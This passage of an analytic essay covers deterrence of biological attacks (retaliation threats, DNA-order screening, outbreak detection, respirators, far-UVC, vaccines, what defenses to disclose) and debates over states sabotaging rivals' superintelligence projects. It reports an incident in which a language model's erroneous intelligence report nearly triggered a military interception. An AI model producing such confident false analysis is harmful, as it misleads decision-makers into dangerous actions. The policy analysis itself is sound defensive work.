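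States can also act outside the treaty. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to three Russian military institutes that it linked to a biological weapons program. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) recommend much more action of this kind, including sanctioning research institutions, limiting experts' movement, conducting cyber operations, and seizing materials on their way to a program. These measures make a program slower and more expensive even if its leaders don't give it up. But the two warn that such measures may drive the work further into hiding and hinder useful science.

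Acting on bad evidence is a greater danger. The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied partly on an informant's account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which he later admitted inventing. Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it did so in secret and lied about the program for years, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. Punishing weapons programs gives a government little reason to end its own unless it can show that it has.

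Faster analysis doesn't remove this danger. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an incident that spring. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it by force.

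Esvelt proposes treating anyone who threatens to use a pandemic agent as an enemy of all humankind, an old legal term (*hostis humani generis*). Lawyers first applied it to pirates, whom any state could capture and try wherever they had committed their crimes. If states applied it to pandemic threats, a blackmailer would know that no country would offer shelter.

The proposal suits blackmail well, because blackmailers have to announce their demands while others can still respond. It does less against someone who prepares in secret. States would also have to agree on who had made a threat, and the 2022 vote suggests that they would split along political lines if the accused were a great power or one of its allies. A regime that expects to be treated as an outlaw forever has no reason to hand over the weapon, so the commitment would probably work better if it offered leniency to those who do.

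### Threats against a limited biological attack

A state planning a limited biological attack expects other governments to survive, so threats of military retaliation can deter the attack. The most famous case is President George H. W. Bush's January 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein.

President George H. W. Bush's January 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein threatened retaliation if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, or supported terrorism against the coalition. Secretary of State James Baker gave it to Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who read it and refused to take it to Baghdad. Iraq could have used biological weapons, since UN inspectors later learned that it had filled missile warheads and bombs with biological agents. It didn't use them, but its troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, even though the letter made the same threat against destroying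 the oil fields.

In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspectors, that Iraq had not used these weapons because it read the letter as a nuclear threat. This is the best evidence that the letter worked, though Aziz may have preferred it to a less flattering explanation. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators instead that using them would have discredited the countries that supported Iraq. The letter probably helped, but Saddam was also keeping the weapons for a threat to his regime. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so it is impossible to say how he would have acted if it had kept advancing.

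Bush had decided not to use nuclear weapons, even if Iraq used chemical ones. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the opposite impression. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in "The Commitment Trap" (2000) that this kind of bluff is dangerous because, if the threat fails to deter an attack, a president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation is under greater pressure to carry it out to protect the country's reputation.

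Nuclear states have kept the ambiguity in their published policies. According to the European Leadership Network, as of November 2024 the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserved the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks, though their wording differed.

| State | Public statement | Position on biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects |
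| Britain | Integrated Review, 2021 | Promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but may reconsider if chemical or biological threats make it necessary |
| France | President Hollande's speech, 2015 | Makes a similar promise only to states that respect their obligations on weapons of mass destruction |
| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, November 2024 | May respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy uses any weapon of mass destruction against Russia or its allies |

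The American position on nuclear retaliation for biological attacks has changed several times. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, even if they attacked with biological weapons. It threatened such attackers with a devastating conventional response, but reserved the right to change the promise as biotechnology advanced. The 2018 review gave nuclear weapons a larger role against "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The 2022 review called deterring nuclear attack their fundamental role and said that the United States would consider using them only in extreme circumstances. It didn't mention biological attack in that promise, but it didn't rule out a nuclear response to one.

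None of these statements binds a leader in a crisis. The Biden administration wrote the 2022 review, so in late 2026 an attacker would learn more from President Trump's words and habits than from it.

Siegmann opposes threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks because the attacks are hard to attribute and the threats weaken the taboo on nuclear use. She also points out that states still accuse one another of running biological weapons programs despite decades of such threats. This is weaker evidence against the threats than it seems, because they concern the use of biological weapons, and a state can build them and still be too frightened to use them. Her point about attribution is stronger, since fear of nuclear retaliation also gives a state more reason to disguise an attack.

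A threat of conventional retaliation is easier to believe because carrying it out would have less severe consequences, but it can still fail. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. The next year, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas. Under threat of American air strikes, it then gave up about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons and materials, though it kept some back. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 after further chemical attacks. Syria's attacks were visible and investigators could study them within days, yet the threat of punishment did more to make Syria surrender weapons than to stop it from using them.

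### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state that expects a rival to gain decisive power through AI might try to stop the project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed building a system of deterrence on this. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has four steps:

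1. One state pulls ahead in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.
2. Its rivals expect it to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and expect a disaster for everyone if it doesn't.
3. They threaten to disrupt the project, beginning with covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If these fail, they may attack data centers and power supplies, and eventually other targets.
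4. Expecting this, no state makes an open attempt to get there first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that sabotaging a rival's AI project is preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur acts before the rival succeeds, so it doesn't have to survive that success. The rival doesn't have to know who sabotaged the project, since it can fear losing the project either way.

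MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, and denial alone may be too weak. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 60 if it succeeded. If the state risks only the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than an 83% chance of working. If successful sabotage is also followed by a punishment that sets the state back another 50, the threshold falls to about 45%.

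Sabotage probably can't reach 83%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites Stuxnet as an example in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The computer worm, often considered a great success, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, more slowly. To deter a determined state, a rival would therefore have to threaten wider attacks, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make escalation more likely.

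Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a project. A state that has to protect its data centers has less to spend on research, and if it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives weaker support to the claim that no state would attempt such a project.

### Can a rival see it coming?

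Sabotage can deter only if each side knows roughly how far the other has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a stand-off of this kind may arise by default, but says it would be stable only if both sides had enough visibility into each other's progress and enough ability to sabotage it.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies would detect a rival's progress toward superintelligence in time. Spies can count chips and data centers, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced AI, some at several sites. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could report it.

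Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a superintelligence project, and attacks. In another, it misses a new design and finds out too late. Each government would know that the other might panic, and so would have a reason to strike first. Spying can add to the tension, because the access a state uses to check on its rival's progress also lets it steal the results.

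Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but blame the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, frightened states would still attack, with less warning and no agreed limits. They propose inspecting data centers and verifying where chips are. MIRI considers this circular because a state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need inspections to see whether its rival had crossed the line that would justify the threat. States have sometimes agreed to inspections without being threatened over a particular violation, so inspections may not need such a threat. But until states obtain them, blaming the race doesn't improve the evidence about what rivals are doing.

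### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections, this recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. MIRI replies that it could happen much faster, and that a line this close to the danger leaves almost no room for error.

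Developers may also approach the line too gradually for anyone to say when they crossed it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) contrasts this with a nuclear missile launch, which is a single unmistakable event. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible in how much laboratories rely on AI systems that write code. No state is known to have attacked a data center in response.

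According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed. With AI research, a rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether anything has happened. Doubt about whether anything has happened is harder to resolve by talking.

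### Would sabotage start a war?

Fear of retaliation may deter a state from carrying out a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might have brought a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, by relying on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expects sabotage also has a reason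 to hurry, since it can escape the threat by finishing before anyone acts.

Better security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if one of them could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, and they compare this to the risk of nuclear war that the United States accepted in the Cuban missile crisis. So the threat is hard to believe early on, when minor sabotage might be enough, and becomes easier to believe later, when carrying it out would be most dangerous.

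Hendrycks and Khoja expect gradual escalation to help because each small attack warns the other side and gives it time to negotiate. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it saw no other way to slow its rivals. This is a fair argument for having options short of war, although a small attack can also look like the start of a large one.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds of three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that in that case China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that, if it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about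 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and the first may be high, because Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no moment of decisive disadvantage approaching.

### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

Governments can't fully prepare both for MAIM and for doing without it. For those who want MAIM to work, Delaney lists among the measures building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the best cybersecurity so that rivals can observe the work. For those who would rather see the United States race ahead, he includes protected data centers, training spread over many sites, and a commitment to severe retaliation against sabotage. Security weak enough to let a rival government observe a laboratory could also let thieves steal its AI system.

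Mazarr favors resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control, and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would also disperse and protect its systems so that it could survive an attack and retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the United States could try to commit in advance not to trample its rivals if it gained a decisive lead. According to the paper, this would be hard if those rivals were already sure of what was coming, but is more promising while they are uncertain.

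A promise of restraint is less useful if superintelligence arrives suddenly, or if the country that builds it loses control of it. MIRI would therefore keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Factories and data centers take years to build and are hard to hide, so other countries would have evidence early enough to negotiate as well as to sabotage. However, countries would give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and would threaten one another over facilities that also have many harmless uses.

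## How denial works and what it consists of

Arrests and sabotage can stop an attack only if someone discovers the preparations in time. Other defenses work even if nobody discovers them. For example, a power plant operator wearing a good enough respirator won't catch an engineered disease, regardless of who released it or whether anyone ever identifies the attacker.

### Two effects from one defense

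A defense that attackers know about can discourage an attack by lowering their chance of success, and it limits the damage if they attack anyway. A threat of punishment can only discourage the attack, since carrying it out saves nobody.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone attempts a catastrophic attack, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 8%. A threat of punishment that deters half of the attempts reduces it to 4%. A defense that halves an attempt's chance of success has the same effect, even if it deters nobody. If the defense also deters half of the attempts, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls to 2%.

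Parthemore and Weber (2021), two former Pentagon officials, wanted the United States to aim openly for both effects in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. U.S. military programs had concentrated on letting troops keep fighting after a biological attack. Parthemore and Weber also wanted to make such attacks so ineffective that adversaries would see no point in preparing them. Their precedent is Able Response, a series of exercises from 2011 to 2015 in which American and South Korean officials practiced responding to a North Korean biological attack. The exercises were partly meant to make North Korea's leaders doubt that an attack was worthwhile, but nobody outside the North Korean government knows whether they did.

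In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) consider both punishment and denial increasingly insufficient and propose resilience as a new framework. But resilience, as they define it, works by reducing adversaries' confidence that an attack will succeed or spread, which is still denial in Snyder's sense. Their framework is mostly a broader version of denial, covering everything from laboratory rules to drug factories.

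### Why the second effect matters most against omnicidal attackers

Esvelt's view that only the certainty of failure can deter zealots follows from their payoffs. Someone who doesn't mind being punished, or dying, loses only the effort of trying. If that effort costs E, and success is worth B, the attacker goes ahead whenever

pB > E

For an attacker whose whole purpose is mass death, B may be far larger than E. If B is 1,000 times E, the attacker gives up only when defenses push the chance of success (p) below 0.1%. An ordinary attacker in the earlier model, who has a 30% chance of being punished after a failure, gives up once p falls below 60%.

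A defense that cuts a zealot's chance of success from 80% to 8% therefore doesn't deter him, but it prevents nine in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Punishment can't stop attacks that it fails to deter. Even if a government can't make failure certain, as Esvelt would require, each defense it builds still makes attacks less likely to succeed.

### Limits on dangerous information

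The earliest defense against a biological attack is to keep the attacker from learning what to make. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that no public source credibly identified a virus that could start a new pandemic, so people with the skill to assemble viruses didn't know which one to choose. To keep it that way, he wants a treaty, modeled on the nuclear test ban, that would ban a small set of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic.

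Supporters of such experiments hope to find dangerous animal viruses before they infect people. Esvelt weighs that benefit against the risk that someone will release a virus once it is publicly identified. By the estimates he cites, nature has more than a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as a typical century has severe natural pandemics. So any one of these viruses has less than a 1% chance of causing a pandemic in a century, or about 0.01% a year. If publicly identifying it creates a 1% yearly chance that someone will release it, identification does a hundred times more harm than good, even if it perfectly prevents the natural outbreak.

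The 1% is a guess, though Esvelt calls it conservative. If the true figure were 0.01%, the two risks would be equal. His argument for the treaty is still fairly strong, because he says vaccine and drug research doesn't need these experiments.

Scientists can also hold back results voluntarily. Esvelt did so when he thought of a way to use gene editing to spread a chosen trait through a wild species, which might help eradicate malaria but could also damage ecosystems. He told nobody until he was confident that such a change would spread slowly and that others could detect it easily and overwrite it. He proposes that outside security experts review risky research before anyone funds it, and that institutions carry insurance against catastrophes their work makes possible, which would require insurers to put a price on the danger.

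Esvelt thinks these policies would cost governments nothing and slow science very little. The institutions paying for the insurance might disagree.

The United States adopted a new policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, according to the director of the National Institutes of Health, the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities. The policy also holds researchers, institutions and funders responsible for reporting risks. There is no international treaty of the kind Esvelt proposed.

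AI makes secrecy harder, because a capable model can supply expertise as well as facts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the government require biosecurity tests before developers release advanced models, and restrict access to the most sensitive biological data. Nobody can withdraw information after it has spread, so these limits mainly give more time to prepare the other defenses.

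### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy DNA made to order. Some suppliers screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening may prevent an attacker who knows what to make from getting the DNA.

Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening would reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In the earlier example, if the number of people able to make a virus fell from three million to 30,000, the chance that any of them wants to end civilization would fall from 95% to 3%. The benefit would probably be smaller than that, because a determined attacker would try harder than most people to get past the screening. The hundredfold figure is also a projection for a system that doesn't yet exist.

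The main cost of screening has been labor, because the software produces false alarms that suppliers pay experts to examine. In 2022 the members of an industry consortium, who supplied about 80% of the world market, did this voluntarily. The SecureDNA project aimed to remove most of the cost by offering suppliers free, automated screening with very few false alarms.

American policy has changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement tied to federal research funding, which an executive order of 2025 then threw into doubt. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a replacement, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms:

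- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

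The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is enforced through federal funding, so it doesn't bind private buyers, and a later administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could make screening a general legal requirement. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for legislation, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*).

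Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts to screen nucleic acid synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread to other countries without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States.

Under the new policy, screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an attempt to buy dangerous DNA may lead to an arrest as well as a refusal.

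In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of the nonprofit Sentinel Bio set goals for 2030 that suggest screening still has far to go. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also say that advances in AI and biotechnology could eventually make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would move their efforts elsewhere.

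### Detecting an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past these barriers and releases a disease, the next defense is to notice it. Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients fall ill in unusual ways, which is too late for a disease designed to stay hidden for years.

Esvelt proposes daily sequencing of all the genetic material in wastewater or air filters from aircraft and airports. Most of it comes from harmless microbes. But anything that causes a pandemic has to spread from person to person, so its genetic fragments become more common at an accelerating rate. A computer that compares samples over time and between cities can flag that growth even if nobody has seen the organism before or become sick from it.

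Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, only 1/32 as many people are infected when a warning comes 20 days sooner.

Esvelt estimated in 2022 that the United States could monitor wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year. A basic worldwide network covering the main air traffic hubs might cost only tens of millions of dollars. Most of the money would go to sequencing, which was quickly getting cheaper.

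Health agencies widely used wastewater testing during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly to track a virus they already knew. That is good evidence that the sampling works, but finding an unknown virus is harder, and Esvelt's case for doing so rests largely on the logic of exponential growth. In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still urging the United States to establish a nationwide monitoring system. They want Congress to set legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how fast it detects a threat, and to create a trust fund so that funding continues between emergencies.

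Detection prevents infections only if people act on it. Gopal and colleagues propose recruiting, in advance, respected scientists and doctors who could examine a suspicious finding within days and publicly vouch for it. They also expect civilians to pay attention if the armed forces order service members and their families to take extreme precautions.

### Protective equipment for essential workers

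Most people can stay at home during a very lethal pandemic if others keep supplying food, water and electricity. Esvelt estimated how many people this would take in the United States.

| Group | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Food and water production | 2.7% |
| Warehousing and distribution | 1.2% |
| Energy | 0.4% |
| Police and national guard | 0.3% |
| Total for food, water, power and order | 4.6% |
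| Total with healthcare (5%) and critical manufacturing (0.6%) | About 10% |

The total rises to 16.5% if it includes everyone officially classed as essential, but that group includes people such as bank staff, many of whom can work from home. The smallest figure is roughly 16 million Americans, and the 10% figure is about 35 million. Some of these people work alone and wouldn't need equipment.

Gopal and colleagues would supply the workers in the first four rows before doctors and nurses. Many patients would die if every healthcare worker stayed at home, but most people would live. If the water stopped running, society would break down, including the hospitals.

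Ordinary masks let too many particles through. An N95 mask is supposed to stop 95% of particles, but in tests N95s blocked only 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. Suppose a worker shares a small room with a measles patient and, without a mask, would breathe in 10,000 infectious doses, which is Esvelt's upper estimate. A mask that blocks 90% would let 1,000 of them through. A powered respirator, which pumps finely filtered air into a hood or mask, would let through one to six if it was in perfect condition and worn properly.

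Powered respirators existed in 2023, but they were expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want a version that at least 90% of people can put on without training, wear all day for months, and talk through with their whole face visible. Their target price is about $200. At that price, equipping the 16 million would cost around $3 billion, and equipping the 35 million about $7 billion. Either sum is less than 1% of annual American military spending. Storage, distribution and spare parts would add to the cost.

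Workers also have to trust the equipment. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed about 10% of patients, some families tried to stop nurses from going to work and threatened to disown them. Most of the nurses went anyway. In a deadlier pandemic, though, a single widely shared story of a worker who infected their children might keep thousands at home, even if the equipment performs well in a laboratory.

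This may be the most important gap in 2026, because no government is known to have stockpiled respirators of this quality for all its essential workers. The technology needs better engineering more than new science. But few customers want to buy millions of respirators for a disaster that may never come, so Esvelt expects that governments will have to buy them.

### Cleaner indoor air

Respirators protect people who choose to wear them, but ventilation, filters and germicidal light protect everyone in a building without any effort on their part. This would be particularly useful against a disease that many people didn't believe in.

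Ventilation can limit the spread of airborne disease. Aircraft cabins change their air more than 20 times an hour, and very few of the large Covid-19 outbreaks began on planes. Ventilating ordinary buildings that well would be expensive and often noisy. Ultraviolet lamps are an alternative. In the 1940s some schools installed them high on the walls, away from the children's eyes and skin, and they helped suppress airborne disease. The lamps worked much less well where the children also shared buses without them.

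Newer lamps, called far-UVC, emit ultraviolet light that destroys viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin or eyes, so they can shine directly on an occupied room. Gopal and colleagues calculate that, at levels within North American workplace safety guidelines, this light inactivates 90% of airborne viruses within a minute. Ventilation that changes an aircraft's air every three minutes would take about seven minutes to remove the same share.

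The evidence on the lamps' safety was encouraging but came from few studies when Esvelt reviewed it in 2022. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure, and human volunteers had tolerated high doses, but one of the main international bodies had declined to raise its exposure limits without more studies. No one had measured how much the lamps reduce infections among people going about their daily lives. Esvelt suggested installing them at many sites of one organization, switching on a random half, and comparing how many people fell ill over a year.

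Far-UVC lamps remain rare in public buildings, and their price may determine how widely they spread. Infectious diseases cost the American economy around $300 billion a year in lost productivity, or about $2,000 per worker, so employers have a reason to pay for clean air whether or not they worry about attacks. In 2022, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square meters. If ten people worked in that space, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker and would have to prevent at least half of the losses from illness to pay for themselves. To spread widely, they need to be much cheaper.

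### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines and drugs are the most familiar defense and have the best record. Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021. One candidate was ready for trials in little more than a month.

Vaccines and drugs are also slow to reach people. It took 586 days to develop the Covid-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The United States now aims to make a vaccine widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new virus, but the Omicron variant spread across much of the world in 100 days. Gopal and colleagues argue that millions of people would have died of Covid-19 even if regulators had approved every vaccine and drug on the first day, because factories and clinics couldn't have supplied them fast enough.

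Esvelt ranks equipment above vaccines mainly because a government can make respirators years in advance and hand them out in days, and the same respirator works against any airborne disease. A vaccine has to match the disease, and researchers can't be sure of finding one. After four decades of work, there is still no vaccine against HIV. An attacker is also unlikely to choose a disease that existing medicines handle well.

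Budgets reflect the opposite ranking. The American Pandemic Preparedness Plan of 2021 proposed spending about $65 billion over several years, more than two thirds of it on vaccines, drugs and other biomedical work. A tenth of that sum would nearly cover respirators for 35 million people at the target price. In August 2025 the US health department began canceling projects worth nearly $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind that arrived fastest in 2020.

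Vaccines and drugs work better against attacks that spread slowly or not at all. Parthemore and Weber note that anthrax doesn't pass between people, so antibiotics stored nearby and vaccination beforehand could prevent most of the deaths. For natural outbreaks, Esvelt wants health services to be able to sequence a new virus within one day, and to make 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of an experimental vaccine within ten days for people around the first patients. Both uses are worth paying for, but neither would protect the electricity supply in the first months of a fast pandemic.

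### What to tell the attacker

A defense can deter only attackers who know about it, but describing it can show them where it is weak, so governments have to decide how much to reveal.

The American smallpox vaccine stockpile is a straightforward example of denial. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and some 500 million people in the century before its eradication. In 2001, the United States had only about 15 million doses of vaccine. After the anthrax letters that year, it announced that it would buy enough for the whole population. Esvelt put the stockpile at 300 million doses in 2022 and cites it as a defense that the government has advertised to deter attacks.

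The announcement gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit, because knowing how many doses exist doesn't help anyone get around the vaccine. The vaccine works well, even when given a few days after exposure, and health workers eradicated the disease by vaccinating the people around each patient. In 2001, disclosing the number of doses would have encouraged an attacker, so a government has to build the defense before publicizing it can help.

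Nobody can show that the smallpox stockpile has deterred anyone, because there are no known attempts at a smallpox attack either since it was created or in the decades before. It also covers only one disease, so an attacker who learns of it may rule out only smallpox.

Early detection is nearly as safe to publicize. Gopal and colleagues think a reliable monitoring system could discourage adversaries from even developing a disease meant to spread unnoticed. Publicizing it would also prepare people to believe a warning. The general method can be public because it works by detecting growth, which every pandemic requires.

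Screening is the hard case, because attackers can order from the least careful supplier. Publishing each company's test results would put pressure on the bad ones, but it would also show attackers which ones they are. Monrad and colleagues therefore include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for 2030, meaning that companies disclose little enough that nobody can easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Similarly, SecureDNA's designers want to screen for newly discovered dangerous sequences without revealing them, since a public list would tell people what to order.

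Governments don't control everything an adversary learns. In September 2021, when Covid-19 had killed more than 650,000 Americans, Parthemore and Weber wrote that analysts feared hostile states would take a new interest in biological weapons after watching the United States struggle with the pandemic. An exercise like Able Response can correct that impression of weakness only if the country's ability to respond has improved.

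Whether announcing a secret defense is worthwhile depends on how many of the potential attackers can be deterred. Suppose the defense has reduced an attacker's chance of success to 30%, but attackers still believe it is 80%. Announcing the defense corrects their belief but reveals enough to raise the true chance to 35%. With the payoffs used earlier, an attacker who expects only a 30% chance of punishment after a failure would attack if they believed their chance of success was 80%, but not if they believed it was 35%. A zealot would attack either way, and the announcement raises their chance of success from 30% to 35%. The announcement therefore reduces the expected number of successful attacks if there are fewer than six zealots for every deterrable attacker.

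If an announcement instead raised the true chance of success to 60%, it would do more harm than good once zealots outnumbered the others. Disclosing a supplier's failed test would help an attacker far more than disclosing the number of doses in a warehouse.

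## Whether denial is enough on its own

A country that could reliably make biological attacks fail might not need to threaten retaliation. American defense specialists have argued since the Covid-19 pandemic about whether denial could ever be that reliable.

### The argument over biological attacks

Parthemore and Weber argued for denial in September 2021, and they thought technology had only recently made it realistic. Laboratories could identify a new pathogen quickly, and South Korea had developed a Covid-19 test in two weeks. They wanted the United States to stop using nuclear threats to deter biological attacks, because they considered such threats risky and less effective than denial.

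Two weeks later the same journal published a reply, *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, by Mauroni (2021), the director of a U.S. Air Force center on deterrence. He argued that there are too many possible attacks for denial to work. One federal list names 67 biological threats to people, animals and plants, and the government had approved vaccines against only two of the ten agents it ranked highest for warfare. "Early warning" meant learning of a release a day or two afterwards, in time to treat people but too late to prevent exposure. He wrote that with hundreds of cities unprotected, no government could convince an adversary that an attack would fail, so punishment should remain the main approach.

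The shortage of vaccines is a good reason not to rely on them, but a weaker reason not to rely on respirators or clean air, which work against many diseases. Mauroni also holds denial to a very high standard, since an attacker who fears punishment may give up once success is merely unlikely. Punishment also depends on identifying the attacker, which his article doesn't discuss.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, mainly about whether denial or punishment should come first. In a second article, for Defense News, Parthemore and Weber said that the threat of conventional punishment would remain alongside denial. They objected to the nuclear threat because a president might not know whether an outbreak was natural and adversaries probably wouldn't believe the threat. Mauroni accepts that denial may work against terrorists if it cuts them off from materials, money and state sponsors.

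Official American thinking now combines denial with the threat of punishment. In March 2026 the National Defense University released a framework for deterring biological weapons that pairs better defenses with attribution and accountability (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for this area, said at the launch that anyone who used biological weapons would "regret their choice".

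In an article, Giordano and DiEuliis, who helped write the framework, argue against relying on denial alone. They object that denial is reactive. Even the best detectors may miss a new agent, and people fall ill before vaccines and drugs are available. They also argue that such defenses penalize attackers too little, and that as more people acquire the necessary skills, the variety of possible attacks grows beyond what defenses can handle.

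Interviews and roundtables are a reasonable way to learn what specialists think, but they can't measure how much a threat of punishment would change an adversary's behavior. The point about numbers is stronger than the point about delay, which applies less to equipment that workers already have when an outbreak begins.

Denial and punishment both need people to carry them out. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or close several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. The Air Force closed Mauroni's center in 2025. Cuts like these make denial less convincing, and losing investigators does the same to the threat of punishment.

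### Repeated attempts

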